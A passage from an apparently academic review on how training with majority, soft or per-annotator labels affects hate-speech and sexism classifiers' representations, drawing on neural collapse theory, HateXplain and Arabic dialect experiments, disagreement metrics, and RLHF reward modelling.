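where W holds the readout's weight vectors, q_i is the target for item *i*, and λ sets the strength of the weight decay. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) proves that, for hard labels, only the collapsed arrangement minimises this total. Every other point where the gradient vanishes has a downhill direction leading away from it. The triangle needs enough room, and *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026) gives the condition, which is at most one class more than there are dimensions. Three classes in BERT's 768 dimensions easily meet it.

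With the readout fixed, the loss on a single post is a convex function of its last-layer hidden state h. Adding the penalty on the length of h makes the total strictly convex, so exactly one hidden state minimizes it. That hidden state depends only on the post's target, not on its wording. Under majority vote, a 2–1 post has the same target as a unanimous post with the same majority label, so the two should end up with the same last-layer hidden state.

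If training got that far, a refitted probe could separate the hateful training posts from the offensive ones perfectly but do no better than chance at telling contested posts from unanimous ones. Majority vote would also magnify small differences. A post with two votes for hate and a post with two votes for offensive can differ by only one annotator's choice, but they would end up at different corners of the triangle, as far apart as a unanimously hateful post and a unanimously normal one.

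The triangle also cannot represent a scale of severity. All three labels are equally far apart, although most people would place offensive between normal and hate. This symmetry requires classes of equal size. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains that with unequal classes, the angles depend on how common each label is, but the labels alone still determine them.

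### Soft labels and the set of possible classes

The theory of soft labels comes from research on how language models learn to predict the next word. The same few words can precede different words in different places, so a context has a soft label that consists of the share of times each word follows it. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, analysed this case in the unconstrained-features model as weight decay shrinks towards zero, which they used as a stand-in for very long training. They showed that the table of scores, with one column for each context, splits into two parts:

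$$L_\lambda\approx L^{\text{in}}+R(\lambda)\,L^{\text{mm}}$$

As λ approaches zero, R(λ) grows without limit. It multiplies L^mm, which depends only on which words ever follow each context. L^mm gives every word that can follow a context the same score, which is higher than the score of any word that never does. L^in stays finite. For any two words that can follow a context, the difference between their scores in L^in is the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies in that context.

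The growing part eventually dominates, so the angle between the hidden states of contexts with the same set of possible next words shrinks to zero, even if the odds of those words differ considerably between contexts. The finite part still encodes the odds, so the model predicts them correctly.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on a four-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 104 words and about 400 distinct contexts from simple children's stories. They trained it until the loss was within about 0.0001 of its theoretical minimum. The angles between its hidden states closely resembled the prediction, and the scores recovered the soft labels. The hidden states for "Boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" were closely aligned, since similar words tend to follow both.

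Zhao and colleagues didn't study annotators, so applying their result to HateXplain is an inference that treats posts as contexts and classes as next words. A post with two votes for hate and one for offensive has the same set of possible labels as a post with one vote for hate and two for offensive, so their representations should converge in direction. A post with three votes for hate has a different set, so its representation should point in a different direction. If each possible set of one or two labels is equally common, the formulas place posts split between hate and offensive halfway between those two corners, 60° from each.

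| Votes | Direction after majority-vote training | Direction after soft-label training | Final gap between hate and offensive scores with soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hate | Hate | Hate | Grows without limit |
| 2 hate, 1 offensive | Hate | Halfway between hate and offensive | 0.69 |
| 1 hate, 2 offensive | Offensive | Halfway between hate and offensive | −0.69 |
| 3 offensive | Offensive | Offensive | Falls without limit |

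The two kinds of contested post converge slowly in direction. By the same formulas, they are still about 14° apart when the average score of hate and offensive is 5 points above the score for normal, and 7° apart when it is 10 points above. At 10 points, a linear probe could still separate them because their score gaps differ by 1.39. But their cosine similarity would be above 0.99, and someone who relied on it could wrongly conclude that the model had lost the difference.

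This inference implies that one vote out of three affects the limiting direction as much as half the votes would, because the direction depends only on which labels received any votes. A single misreading would rotate the direction for an otherwise unanimous post by 60°. With many annotators, nearly every item receives at least one vote for each side. In a dataset like DICES with 104 raters per conversation, but only the labels safe and unsafe, no score would need to grow without limit if every conversation had at least one vote for each label. The hidden states would spread out along one line according to the log-odds of unsafe, at 0 for an even split, 1.10 for 78 unsafe votes to 26 safe, and 4.63 for 103 to 1.

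Such a line would be a concept direction that represents degrees of harm, much like the direction a linear probe is used to find. Whether soft labels produce separate clusters or a graded scale may therefore depend on how many people labelled each item.

Annotators may have the same 2–1 split on two posts for different reasons, such as a slur in one and contempt for a group in the other. Both posts then get the same soft label, and the convexity argument implies that they also get the same hidden state. The model would therefore represent two different concepts of hate as one.

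In a per-annotator model, a post on which annotator A dissents has different targets from one on which annotator B dissents, so the two posts' optimal hidden states can differ. But when only a few people label each post, by the same reasoning these states can also differ merely because different people labelled the posts. A real network could learn such differences only by memorising them, unless the text predicted who would label each post.

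### Random errors and unseen items

Neural collapse concerns items in the training set, whereas a released model mostly handles new ones. *Memorization-Dilation* (Nguyen, Levie and colleagues, 2022) studied how random label errors in training affect the hidden states of items the network has never seen. An image with a wrong label usually looks like the other images of its true class. To fit the wrong label, the network must give it a hidden state far from theirs, so it learns to respond strongly to small, meaningless details. It then responds to such details in new images too, so their hidden states scatter.

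Nguyen and colleagues measured both halves of this process. Memorization is the total distance between the mislabelled training items and the average unseen item of their true class:

$$\text{mem}=\sum_{i\ \text{mislabelled}}\lVert h_i-h^{*}_{\text{true class}}\rVert$$

Dilation is the spread of unseen items within their classes relative to the distance between classes,

$$\mathcal{NC}_1^{\text{test}}=\frac{1}{N}\,\text{trace}\left(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

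where N is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of hidden states within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages, and the dagger marks a form of matrix inverse. Complete collapse on unseen items would give a dilation of zero.

For their main experiments, Nguyen and colleagues took two classes from each of four image datasets, MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They replaced between 2.5% and 40% of the training labels with random ones. With two classes, a random label is correct half the time, so at most about 20% of the labels were wrong. The networks had nine hidden layers of 2,048 neurons, far more than the task required, but only two numbers in the last hidden state. They trained each version for 200 passes through the data and repeated every experiment ten times.

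The square root of the dilation increased roughly linearly with memorization on all four datasets, as long as memorization was not too large. The trend was similar but less clear with three, five and ten classes, and when Nguyen and colleagues moved a random part of each class into a new class of its own.

They then built the straight-line relationship into the unconstrained-features model as an assumption, which they took from the experiments and did not derive. In their version, the optimiser can move mislabelled items away from their true class only if the clusters for everything else widen. Their theorem covers only two classes and low noise, and it doesn't account for the memorization of correctly labelled items, which also occurs.

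If three annotators each misread 20% of posts independently, and there are only two classes, their majority label would be wrong for 10.4% of posts. That error rate is within the range Nguyen and colleagues tested, so majority labels with that many errors could plausibly scatter the hidden states of new posts. Single labels, with a 20% error rate, should scatter them more.

Systematic disagreement should have a different effect, because a network can learn it without memorising. If some annotators flag every quoted slur, the model's representations of new posts with quoted slurs should move together, along something like a new concept direction, instead of scattering. The memorization-dilation experiments can't test this.

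The effect of flipped labels also depends on how long training lasts. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) describes how a small network trained on 100 examples, each with a 10% chance of a flipped label, first learns the pattern that the classes share and later memorises the noise in individual examples. Without flipped labels, the network mainly learned the shared pattern throughout training. Brief fine-tuning might therefore end before random label errors have much effect.

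These measures are hard to apply directly to a contested post because they define memorization relative to a true class, and there may be no true class if annotators have different concepts of hate. The same problem affects a newer measure in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), which quantifies how much a model's predictions depend on its training labels, given the true class.

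### Label smoothing and human soft labels

Label smoothing also turns hard labels into probabilities, but without consulting the annotators. It takes a small share α from the chosen class and spreads it evenly over all K classes:

$$q_k^{\text{smooth}}=(1-\alpha)\,y_k+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

where y_k is 1 for the chosen class and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1, every post whose majority label is hate receives the target [0.933, 0.033, 0.033], in the order hate, normal, offensive. The best score gap is now finite, at ln 28 or about 3.3, but it is the same for unanimous and contested posts, so their hidden states should still merge. The human soft label for the 2–1 post, by contrast, gives all the remaining probability to offensive and none to normal.

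Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, studied how smoothing changes hidden states by projecting the last hidden layer of image classifiers onto a plane through three classes. Each class formed a broad cluster when the network was trained on hard labels. With smoothing, the clusters were tight and formed regular triangles, even when accuracy was about the same. In one example, with toy poodles, miniature poodles and tench (a kind of fish), the network trained on hard labels placed images along a continuous range between the tench and the poodles. Its hidden states therefore recorded how similar each poodle image was to a tench. Smoothing erased almost all of this information.

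Müller and colleagues estimated the loss of information by measuring how much information the difference between two class scores carried about which of 600 training images was the input. This information first rose during training and then fell, and it fell further with smoothing. Late in training it was only slightly above one bit (log 2), which is just enough to tell which of the two classes the image belongs to.

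This loss of information hurt smaller "student" networks trained to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with hard labels had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing did better, at 0.59%, but its student did worse, at 0.91%, apparently because smoothing had removed information about similarities between classes that the student could have learned from.

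Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, connected the effect to neural collapse. In image classifiers trained for 800 epochs, smoothing led to faster and more complete collapse than hard labels did. They explained this partly by the loss, which with smoothing reaches its minimum only when the model gives equal probability to all classes except the chosen one. For a post that one annotator called offensive and nobody called normal, that minimum contradicts the votes by treating those two labels as equally likely.

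Smoothing helps if disagreement is mostly error, though it also discards real differences in judgement. Nguyen and colleagues found that networks with smoothing memorised fewer of the wrong labels, and that their hidden states for unseen images scattered less as a result. In a larger test with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, replacing 30% of the labels at random reduced accuracy from 78.5% to 52.5% without smoothing, and from 78.9% to 55.3% with it. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) makes a different argument for human soft labels, that a classifier outputs a distribution and so should train on the annotators' distribution instead of a single class.

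### How far the assumptions hold

The experiments with label smoothing show that real networks stop short of the theoretical end point. In the unconstrained-features model, hard labels also erase every difference within a class, but the networks that Müller and colleagues trained on hard labels retained broad clusters. A hate speech classifier trained on majority votes for a few epochs may therefore still distinguish contested posts from unanimous ones, though less clearly than before.

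*Structure Before Collapse* shows that a model's internal structure can depend heavily on when training stops. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis trained small transformers on 800 inputs that each described a coloured shape, with eight labels such as "red circle". The labels were separate categories, with nothing to mark a red circle as more similar to a red square than to a blue star. Early in training, the hidden states still grouped the inputs by shared colour and shape. In some models, this grouping accounted for almost all of the structure. It then faded, and by epoch 10,000 the largest models had moved towards equal distances between all eight labels. The researchers also proved that, in a simplified version of the network, the first training step already favours similarities among the inputs.

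If text classifiers behave the same way, the similarity between a mildly hateful post and an offensive one should survive short training and disappear only after very long training. A model may also learn some concepts before others. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) found in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* that networks first learn the directions that explain most of the pattern in the labels. Their mathematical argument uses a simpler loss than cross-entropy. Applied to HateXplain, it suggests that a model could learn the difference between harmful and normal posts before it learns finer differences among the contested ones.

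Treating hidden states as free variables is a cruder simplification, because a real network has to compute them from the text. *CÆNL* (2026) notes that this leaves out how a complete network learns its features, and that in some deeper versions of the model, solutions that use fewer dimensions outperform neural collapse. But *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) extends the claim that neural collapse is optimal to two widely used architectures. Training does not necessarily reach an optimum, however, and a developer may stop it long before then.

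Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, took the data into account by studying a three-layer network. They proved that training can collapse the differences within each class, and that this collapse accompanies a very small error on new data when the classes are well separated. Hate and offensive are probably least well separated among contested posts, so the guarantee may fail for those posts. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports such a failure even for ordinary images, where an 18-layer network's training items collapsed but its test items did not. The prediction that 2–1 and unanimous posts merge is therefore safest when limited to posts in the training set.

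This prediction also concerns the last layer. In the experiments with coloured shapes, labels determined the arrangement most strongly near the readout, while earlier layers could retain the similarities among inputs. The prediction applies more readily to classifiers than to chatbots. A classifier for three classes has plenty of dimensions, but a language model that answers in words usually has more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its hidden state. Müller and colleagues describe a translation model with about 30,000 possible tokens and 512 dimensions, which make a perfectly even arrangement impossible. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues assume at least as many dimensions as words, and they acknowledge that current language models aren't trained to the point their theory describes.

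None of these analyses starts from a pretrained model. The starting point does not affect the optimum in the unconstrained-features model, but fine-tuning begins with hidden states that already distinguish slurs, quotations and insults, and may end with most of that structure intact. A low-rank adapter restricts the possible changes further.

The gradient formula holds at every step, whatever the starting point, and it shows which posts have the most influence early on. Suppose a pretrained model with a new readout gives hate a probability of 95% for a unanimous post and 67% for a contested one. If both have the hard label hate, the gradient on the hate score has a magnitude of 0.05 for the first and 0.33 for the second, nearly seven times as large. Almost half of HateXplain's training posts are contested, so such posts could account for most of the gradient. The formula can't show whether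 the readout or the layers below it will change more, since the updates to both depend on the same error.

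## Classifiers trained on majority, soft and individual labels

Hard and soft labels are identical for unanimous items, so any difference in their effect must come from the contested ones. The simplest test is to train the same network on the same texts several times, changing only the labels, and compare the predictions on contested and unanimous items separately.

### Three versions of one hate speech classifier

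Muhumuza and colleagues ran this test with their three BERT classifiers, training each for three passes through HateXplain. Overall accuracy was about 69% for all three, but accuracy varied widely between groups of posts.

| | Hard labels | Soft labels | Per-annotator heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 0.801 | 0.802 | 0.826 |
| Accuracy, contested posts | 0.579 | 0.577 | 0.545 |
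| Accuracy, posts split between hate and offensive | 0.595 | 0.605 | 0.553 |
| Accuracy, contested posts with the majority label offensive | 0.454 | 0.462 | 0.245 |
| Confidence when wrong on posts split between hate and offensive | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

Soft labels made no significant difference to accuracy on any group of contested posts. The per-annotator model did slightly better on unanimous posts and worse on contested ones. Almost all of the drop came from contested posts with the majority label "offensive", the middle label, which the model mostly stopped predicting. The totals imply that its accuracy on contested posts with the majority label "normal" rose from about 57% with hard labels to 71%.

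Part of this may come from how the model produces its answer. It averages the probabilities of 106 heads, most of which belong to annotators who never saw the post, and the test compares this average with the majority label of the three who labeled it. If the wider pool would call a post normal but two of the three called it offensive, the model's answer counts as an error.

Confidence here is the probability a model gives to the label it chose. It fell from 0.710 to 0.495 on errors, and Muhumuza and colleagues describe the per-annotator model as appropriately uncertain. But averaging many heads lowers confidence on any post where the heads differ, even if the annotators agreed. Showing that the model recognises disagreement would require a larger drop in confidence on contested posts than on unanimous ones.

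### The best possible score on a split vote

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changing the training objective can't solve the problem, and that the solution has to be a change in how annotators are recruited and what they are asked. They base this on the finding that none of the three methods raised accuracy on contested posts. But accuracy on these posts means agreement with two out of three annotators, and there is a limit to how well any model can predict that.

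Suppose that a share *p* of all possible annotators would call a post hate and the rest would call it offensive. Three annotators drawn at random produce two votes for hate and one for offensive with probability 3p²(1 − p), and the reverse with probability 3p(1 − p)². Among the cases where the three disagree, the share with a hate majority is therefore

$$\frac{p^2(1-p)}{p^2(1-p)+p(1-p)^2}=p$$

If 60% of annotators would call a post hate, a model that estimated this share exactly would still match the majority label only 60% of the time when the vote was split. The hard-label and soft-label models scored about 60% on posts split between hate and offensive. If instead every post had one correct label and each annotator got it wrong 20% of the time, the limit would be 80%, and the models would have fallen well short of it. With three votes per post, we can't tell which situation applies, so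 we don't know how much the three methods could have improved.

Part of the gap between 80% on unanimous posts and 58% on contested ones also comes from the measure itself. An annotator picked at random from a post's three matches the majority label every time on a unanimous post, but only two times in three on a contested one.

A fairer score would count agreement with every vote. According to Muhumuza and colleagues, the hard-label model matched the minority annotator on 29.1% of contested posts, compared with 30.8% for soft labels and 30.7% for per-annotator heads. Combined with the accuracies above, these figures imply that the models agreed with roughly 48%, 49% and 47% of the individual votes on contested posts, out of a possible 67%. The three methods are nearly tied on this measure too, but all are far below the maximum, which is a reason to think training could still improve them.

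The conclusion also rests on one dataset and one way of combining heads. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can hide minority views that individual heads have learned. They suggest jury learning, in which developers choose how much weight each group of annotators gets, but HateXplain has no demographic data on its annotators.

### Sexism in three Arabic dialects

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, repeated the comparison with better-documented annotators. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether every comment in that dialect was sexist. The annotators disagreed on 34.1% of the comments.

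Carelessness can explain only a small part of these splits. The annotators scored at least 95.3% on hidden test items with clear answers, and they repeated their earlier label 93.4% of the time when they saw 96 comments again. If each label has an independent probability e of being a slip, one person's two labels differ with probability 2e(1 − e), and three people split with probability 3e(1 − e), which is 1.5 times as high. The 6.6% inconsistency rate therefore suggests that slips should split the annotators on about 10% of comments. Much of the remaining disagreement may come from different thresholds for calling a comment sexist, since one Moroccan annotator applied the label to 33% of comments and another to 55%.

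Bazaid and Zubiaga fine-tuned two Arabic BERT models, MARBERT and AraBERT, with hard labels, soft labels or per-annotator heads, using at most five passes through the data and three random seeds each. They tested the models on each of three dialects and on all three together, which gives eight pairs of model and test set. Neither soft labels nor per-annotator heads clearly changed macro-F1 in any of the 16 comparisons with hard labels. Macro-F1 compares the model's answers with the majority label and gives each class equal weight.

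They also measured how close the models came to the annotators' votes. If *s* is the share of annotators who called a comment sexist and ŝ is the model's estimate of that share, the Manhattan distance between the two distributions is

$$\mathrm{MD}=2\,\lvert s-\hat{s}\rvert$$

Averaged over the two models and three dialects, the distance was 0.508 with hard labels, 0.486 with soft labels and 0.470 with per-annotator heads. The improvement was statistically clear in only a minority of comparisons. The per-annotator figure also has a small built-in advantage, because Bazaid and Zubiaga computed ŝ for that model as the share of heads that predicted "sexist". That share can be exactly 0 or 1, which a single model's probability never quite reaches, so the distance is zero on a unanimous comment that all three heads classify correctly.

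The average hides opposite effects. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators on contested comments in seven of the eight pairs, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six. For example, if training on soft labels lowers the predicted probability that a comment is sexist from 0.9 to 0.8, the distance falls from 0.47 to 0.27 when two of three annotators called the comment sexist, but rises from 0.2 to 0.4 when all three did. A model can produce both changes by dividing all its scores by the same constant before converting them to probabilities, without any information about which comments people disagree on.

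To test whether the models could identify contested comments, Bazaid and Zubiaga ranked comments by how close each model's prediction was to 0.5. They scored the ranking by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen contested comment ranks above a randomly chosen unanimous one. Guessing would score 0.5. The models trained on soft labels scored between 0.604 and 0.664. A classifier that uses only weighted word counts scored between 0.586 and 0.600, so the soft-label models beat it by just 0.01 to 0.08.

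The models trained on hard labels scored between 0.580 and 0.652, although their training labels didn't show which votes were split. Soft labels raised the score in seven of the eight pairs, but by no more than 0.039. Since a model's output depends only on its last hidden state, that state must still contain some information about which new comments are borderline, even after training on majority votes. The theory of neural collapse predicts that the difference between borderline and clear comments disappears for training items after very long training, but it evidently hadn't disappeared for unseen comments after five passes through the data.

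Bazaid and Zubiaga chose the version of each hard-label model with the best macro-F1 on held-out comments, but the version of each soft-label model with the lowest Manhattan distance. Some of the difference between the two kinds of model may therefore come from these different selection criteria rather than the labels.

### More annotators, frozen embeddings

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* compared soft labels with hard labels on three datasets, and soft labels did better. In ChaosNLI, 100 annotators per item judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. POPQUORN has politeness ratings from about seven people per text, and the third dataset contains hard-to-classify images with about 50 judgements each.

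| Dataset | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, soft labels | KL divergence, hard labels | KL divergence, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| Images | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

KL divergence is the cross-entropy minus the lowest cross-entropy possible for the annotators' distribution, so a perfect prediction scores zero. Training on soft labels lowered KL divergence significantly on all three datasets over ten random seeds. The paper reports an average reduction of 32%, but the reductions calculated from its table are 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%. Accuracy improved significantly only on ChaosNLI.

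The number of annotators probably explains part of the contrast with HateXplain. If 60% of people favour one of two labels, a majority of three annotators will choose that label 65% of the time, and a majority of 100 will choose it about 97% of the time. A model that has learned what most people think can therefore score well on ChaosNLI, but its score on HateXplain depends much more on which three people labelled each post.

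Even with 100 annotators, the models were poor at identifying the contested items. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the spread of the annotators' labels and the spread of the model's prediction rose from 0.130 to 0.284, which still accounts for only about 8% of the variation. On the images, it rose from 0.353 to 0.493.

These experiments trained only a small two-layer network on top of fixed text and image embeddings from pretrained models. Because the embeddings were identical for hard and soft labels, all of the improvement came from how the network used them.

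Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, also report a gain from soft labels, this time with a fully fine-tuned model. Their task was to find tweets that leave part of an argument unstated. Macro-F1 rose from 0.647 to 0.676, but the test set had 149 tweets, and the model classified three more of them correctly. They changed the loss function along with the labels, and they note that the result doesn't isolate the effect of disagreement.

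### A competition on learning from disagreement

Shared tasks, in which teams compete on the same data, test a wider range of methods but with fewer controls. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 15 teams and four datasets, covering sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference between sentences. Teams predicted either the distribution of labels for each item or the label each annotator would give.

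On the irony dataset, which was the largest, the best system's predicted distributions had a Manhattan distance of 0.422 from the annotators' labels, compared with 0.518 for a baseline that gave every item the most frequent distribution in the training data. Predicting individual annotators' labels was harder. The winning team got 28.9% wrong, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that always gave the most common answer, and no other team beat that baseline significantly. The dataset has 506 annotators, so there is little evidence about most of them.

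Results were much better on the two datasets where the same four people had labelled everything. On inference, the best system's error rate was 12.4%, compared with 34.5% for the baseline. But the leading systems had access to the annotators' written explanations, which can reveal the labels they were written to justify.

The three highest-ranked teams all predicted individual annotators' labels and then combined the predictions into a distribution. Leonardelli and colleagues take this as a sign that understanding annotators' behaviour improves predictions overall. This is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, because the teams also differed in model size, extra training data and use of the explanations. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show whether these methods work for new annotators.

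### How the metric changes the winner

Some of the conflict between these results comes from the metrics. For example, suppose two annotators labeled a post hate and one labeled it offensive, and four models each assign a different probability to hate and the remainder to offensive.

| Probability of hate | Matches the majority | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | Yes | 2.30 | 0.66 |
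| 0.99 | Yes | 1.54 | 0.65 |
| 0.67 | Yes | 0.64 | 0 |
| 0.45 | No | 0.73 | 0.43 |

By accuracy and F1, the first three models are equally good and the last is wrong. By cross-entropy and Manhattan distance, the last model is better than the first two. The first two models' predictions differ by less than 0.01, but their cross-entropy differs sharply because cross-entropy is very high when a model gives almost no probability to a label that an annotator chose.

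Even the perfect prediction has a cross-entropy of 0.64, because cross-entropy can't fall below the entropy of the annotators' distribution. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), the previous edition of the competition, notes this limit, which makes scores look worse on datasets with more disagreement. In 2025, the organisers replaced cross-entropy with Manhattan distance and, for labels on a scale, Wasserstein distance.

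Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose all three annotators labeled a post as hate. Model A gives 0.5 probability to hate and 0.5 to normal, and model B gives 0.4 to hate and 0.6 to offensive. Model A is closer to the annotators by Manhattan distance, at 1.0 against 1.2. If the labels form a scale from normal through offensive to hate, model B is closer by Wasserstein distance, at 0.6 against 1.0, because its misplaced probability is only one step away. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) notes that with two labels, both metrics always rank the same model first.

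Choosing Wasserstein distance for hate speech therefore assumes that normal, offensive and hate are points on one scale of severity. That assumption fits annotators who differ only in where they set the thresholds between labels. If they have different concepts of hate, an offensive post may not lie between a normal and a hateful one, and the metric would give models better scores for predicting neighbouring labels that the annotators don't see as close.

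Manhattan distance has a less obvious bias, in that it can favour confident predictions over averages. Suppose a model can't tell ten comments apart, and nobody called six of them sexist but everybody called the other four sexist. Cross-entropy is lowest if the model predicts 0.4 for all ten, but Manhattan distance is lowest if it predicts 0. One team in the 2025 competition, PromotionGo, trained its model directly on this kind of distance and tied for first place in predicting distributions on irony.

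*Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) points out that a model tested only on contested items can score well by predicting about 0.5 for everything. For a 2–1 split, this gives a Manhattan distance of 0.33 from the annotators' label distribution. That is half the distance of a model that confidently picks the majority label, although the model predicting 0.5 has learned nothing about the text.

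In EXIST 2023, a competition on detecting sexism in tweets, the team that ranked highest against majority labels came between 14th and 16th against the distribution of labels, according to Bazaid and Zubiaga. But the rankings by F1 and by cross-entropy in *SemEval-2023 Task 11* were fairly similar, so changing the type of label used for scoring doesn't always reverse the ranking. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), BERT models trained on hard labels had the best F1, and those trained on soft labels had the best cross-entropy. That study's hard labels marked an emotion as present if any annotator had chosen it.

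Results on HateXplain are mixed under a second pair of methods. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained BERT both to classify posts and to attend to the words that annotators had highlighted. With one method, the hard and soft versions had almost the same F1 (0.682 and 0.678), but the soft version's predictions were much closer to the annotators' labels (a divergence of 0.118 against 0.180). With the other method, the hard version did better than a soft version on both F1 (0.699 against 0.687) and divergence (0.125 against 0.139). The soft versions also used softer highlights and in some cases a different loss, and each result comes from a single random seed.

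In the broadest comparison, *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 training methods on six datasets with six metrics. Training on individual annotations or soft labels, which both keep the disagreement, did best across the metrics. These methods even did better than training directly on new metrics that Kurniawan and colleagues designed for such data, so PromotionGo's strategy isn't always the best.

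F1 also doesn't show what kind of errors a model makes. Bazaid and Zubiaga compared their fine-tuned models with GPT-5.6 Terra, a large language model that they prompted with the annotators' definition of sexism and a few examples. On the combined test set, its macro-F1 was 0.799, close to AraBERT's 0.771, but 71–86% of its errors were false alarms, compared with 42–58% for the fine-tuned models. Of the 89 false alarms that only GPT-5.6 Terra raised, 35 were religious advice on modesty or similar prescriptions, and all three annotators had judged 23 of those not sexist. A lower threshold alone could explain the higher share of false alarms, but a different concept of sexism would better explain why many of them were about one subject.

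### What demographics add

If disagreement follows group lines, telling a model who the annotator is should improve its predictions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, tested this with language models on DICES, POPQUORN and D3CODE, a dataset of offensiveness ratings from different cultures. They write each judgement as a sum,

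$$y=c(x)+\delta(x,z)+\varepsilon$$

where c(x) is how a broad population would judge text x, δ is the shift associated with the annotator's demographic profile z, and ε is whatever is particular to the person.

One version of the model received only the text, another also received the demographic profile, and a third reasoned explicitly about how the profile might affect the judgement. After training, the profile didn't improve predictions of individual ratings. F1 was 0.357 without it, 0.355 with it and 0.351 with explicit reasoning. The profile did improve predictions of the average rating for each text. When Wang and colleagues averaged the model's predictions for each text, the mean squared error fell from 0.120 without the profile to 0.095 with it and 0.075 with explicit reasoning.

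Their explanation is that averaging over *n* annotators divides the variance of the personal component ε by *n* but leaves systematic group differences in place, so a small demographic effect becomes easier to see. The effect is small. No single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation among people who rated the same text, or more than 1.7% in DICES. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

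Part of the gain from averaging may arise because any extra input that varies the model's answers could bring their average closer to the middle. A model given only the text tends to give the same yes-or-no answer for every annotator, so its average tends to stay near 0 or 1 even when people are evenly split. But Wang and colleagues also had the models estimate the population's view directly, as a number between 0 and 1, and demographic information improved these estimates too, which is harder to explain this way.

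An annotator's past labels seem to be more informative than their demographics. The winning team in the 2025 competition found that including examples of a person's earlier judgements brought large gains, while demographics had a negligible effect. Another team, using a smaller model, did benefit from including nationality and ethnicity, so the value of demographics may depend on what other information the model has.

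### Same predictions, different networks

Predictions can rule out some explanations of what fine-tuning changed. For example, if fine-tuning reverses the order in which a model ranks two posts by hatefulness, a threshold shift alone can't be the cause. Accuracy, F1 and the distance measures don't test for such reversals, because they can all change while the ranking stays the same.

When Muhumuza and colleagues replaced hard labels with per-annotator heads, accuracy on contested offensive posts fell from 45% to 25%. Even a full record of the scores wouldn't show where in the network the change took place, because several different changes could produce the same scores. The shared network may represent these posts as before, and the label may be lost when the heads' predictions are averaged. Alternatively, the posts' hidden states may have shifted past the heads' thresholds, the concept directions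 may have rotated, or the representations of offensive and normal posts may now overlap.

In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, predictions moved closer to the annotators' judgments while the embeddings stayed exactly the same. By contrast, *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) reports image classifiers that performed about equally well but had substantially different internal representations. For the HateXplain models, one could fit the same kind of linear probe to the hidden states of the hard-label and per-annotator versions. If the probes identified the contested offensive posts equally well in both, the shared network would still represent the distinction, and it would be lost in the heads or in the averaging.

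## Language models tuned on disagreeing ratings and preferences

Chatbot developers often ask annotators to compare responses instead of classifying single texts. A contested item is then a pair of responses to one prompt that annotators ranked differently. Most experiments on such data measure the tuned model's outputs, so they provide only indirect evidence about its internal concepts. Many of the disagreements are about length or format rather than harm or truth.

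### How preference tuning loses disagreement

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use annotators' preferences to train a reward model, a language model that ends in a single number r for each response. The most common training objective, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is based on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B is

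$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

A reinforcement learning algorithm, such as PPO or GRPO, then adjusts the chatbot so that its responses earn higher rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

Language models are often tuned on data that no longer records annotators' disagreement. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports that typical alignment datasets reduce several annotators' votes to a majority label, and that several prominent deployments used only such labels for training.

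Soft labels keep the vote shares, but a single reward can express them only through the margin r_A − r_B, which should be zero for an even split. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that the model shrinks the margin when annotators disagree instead of representing the disagreement as uncertainty. The margin should therefore be zero both for two nearly identical refusals, because nobody cares which one they get, and for a refusal and a full answer if half the annotators strongly prefer each.

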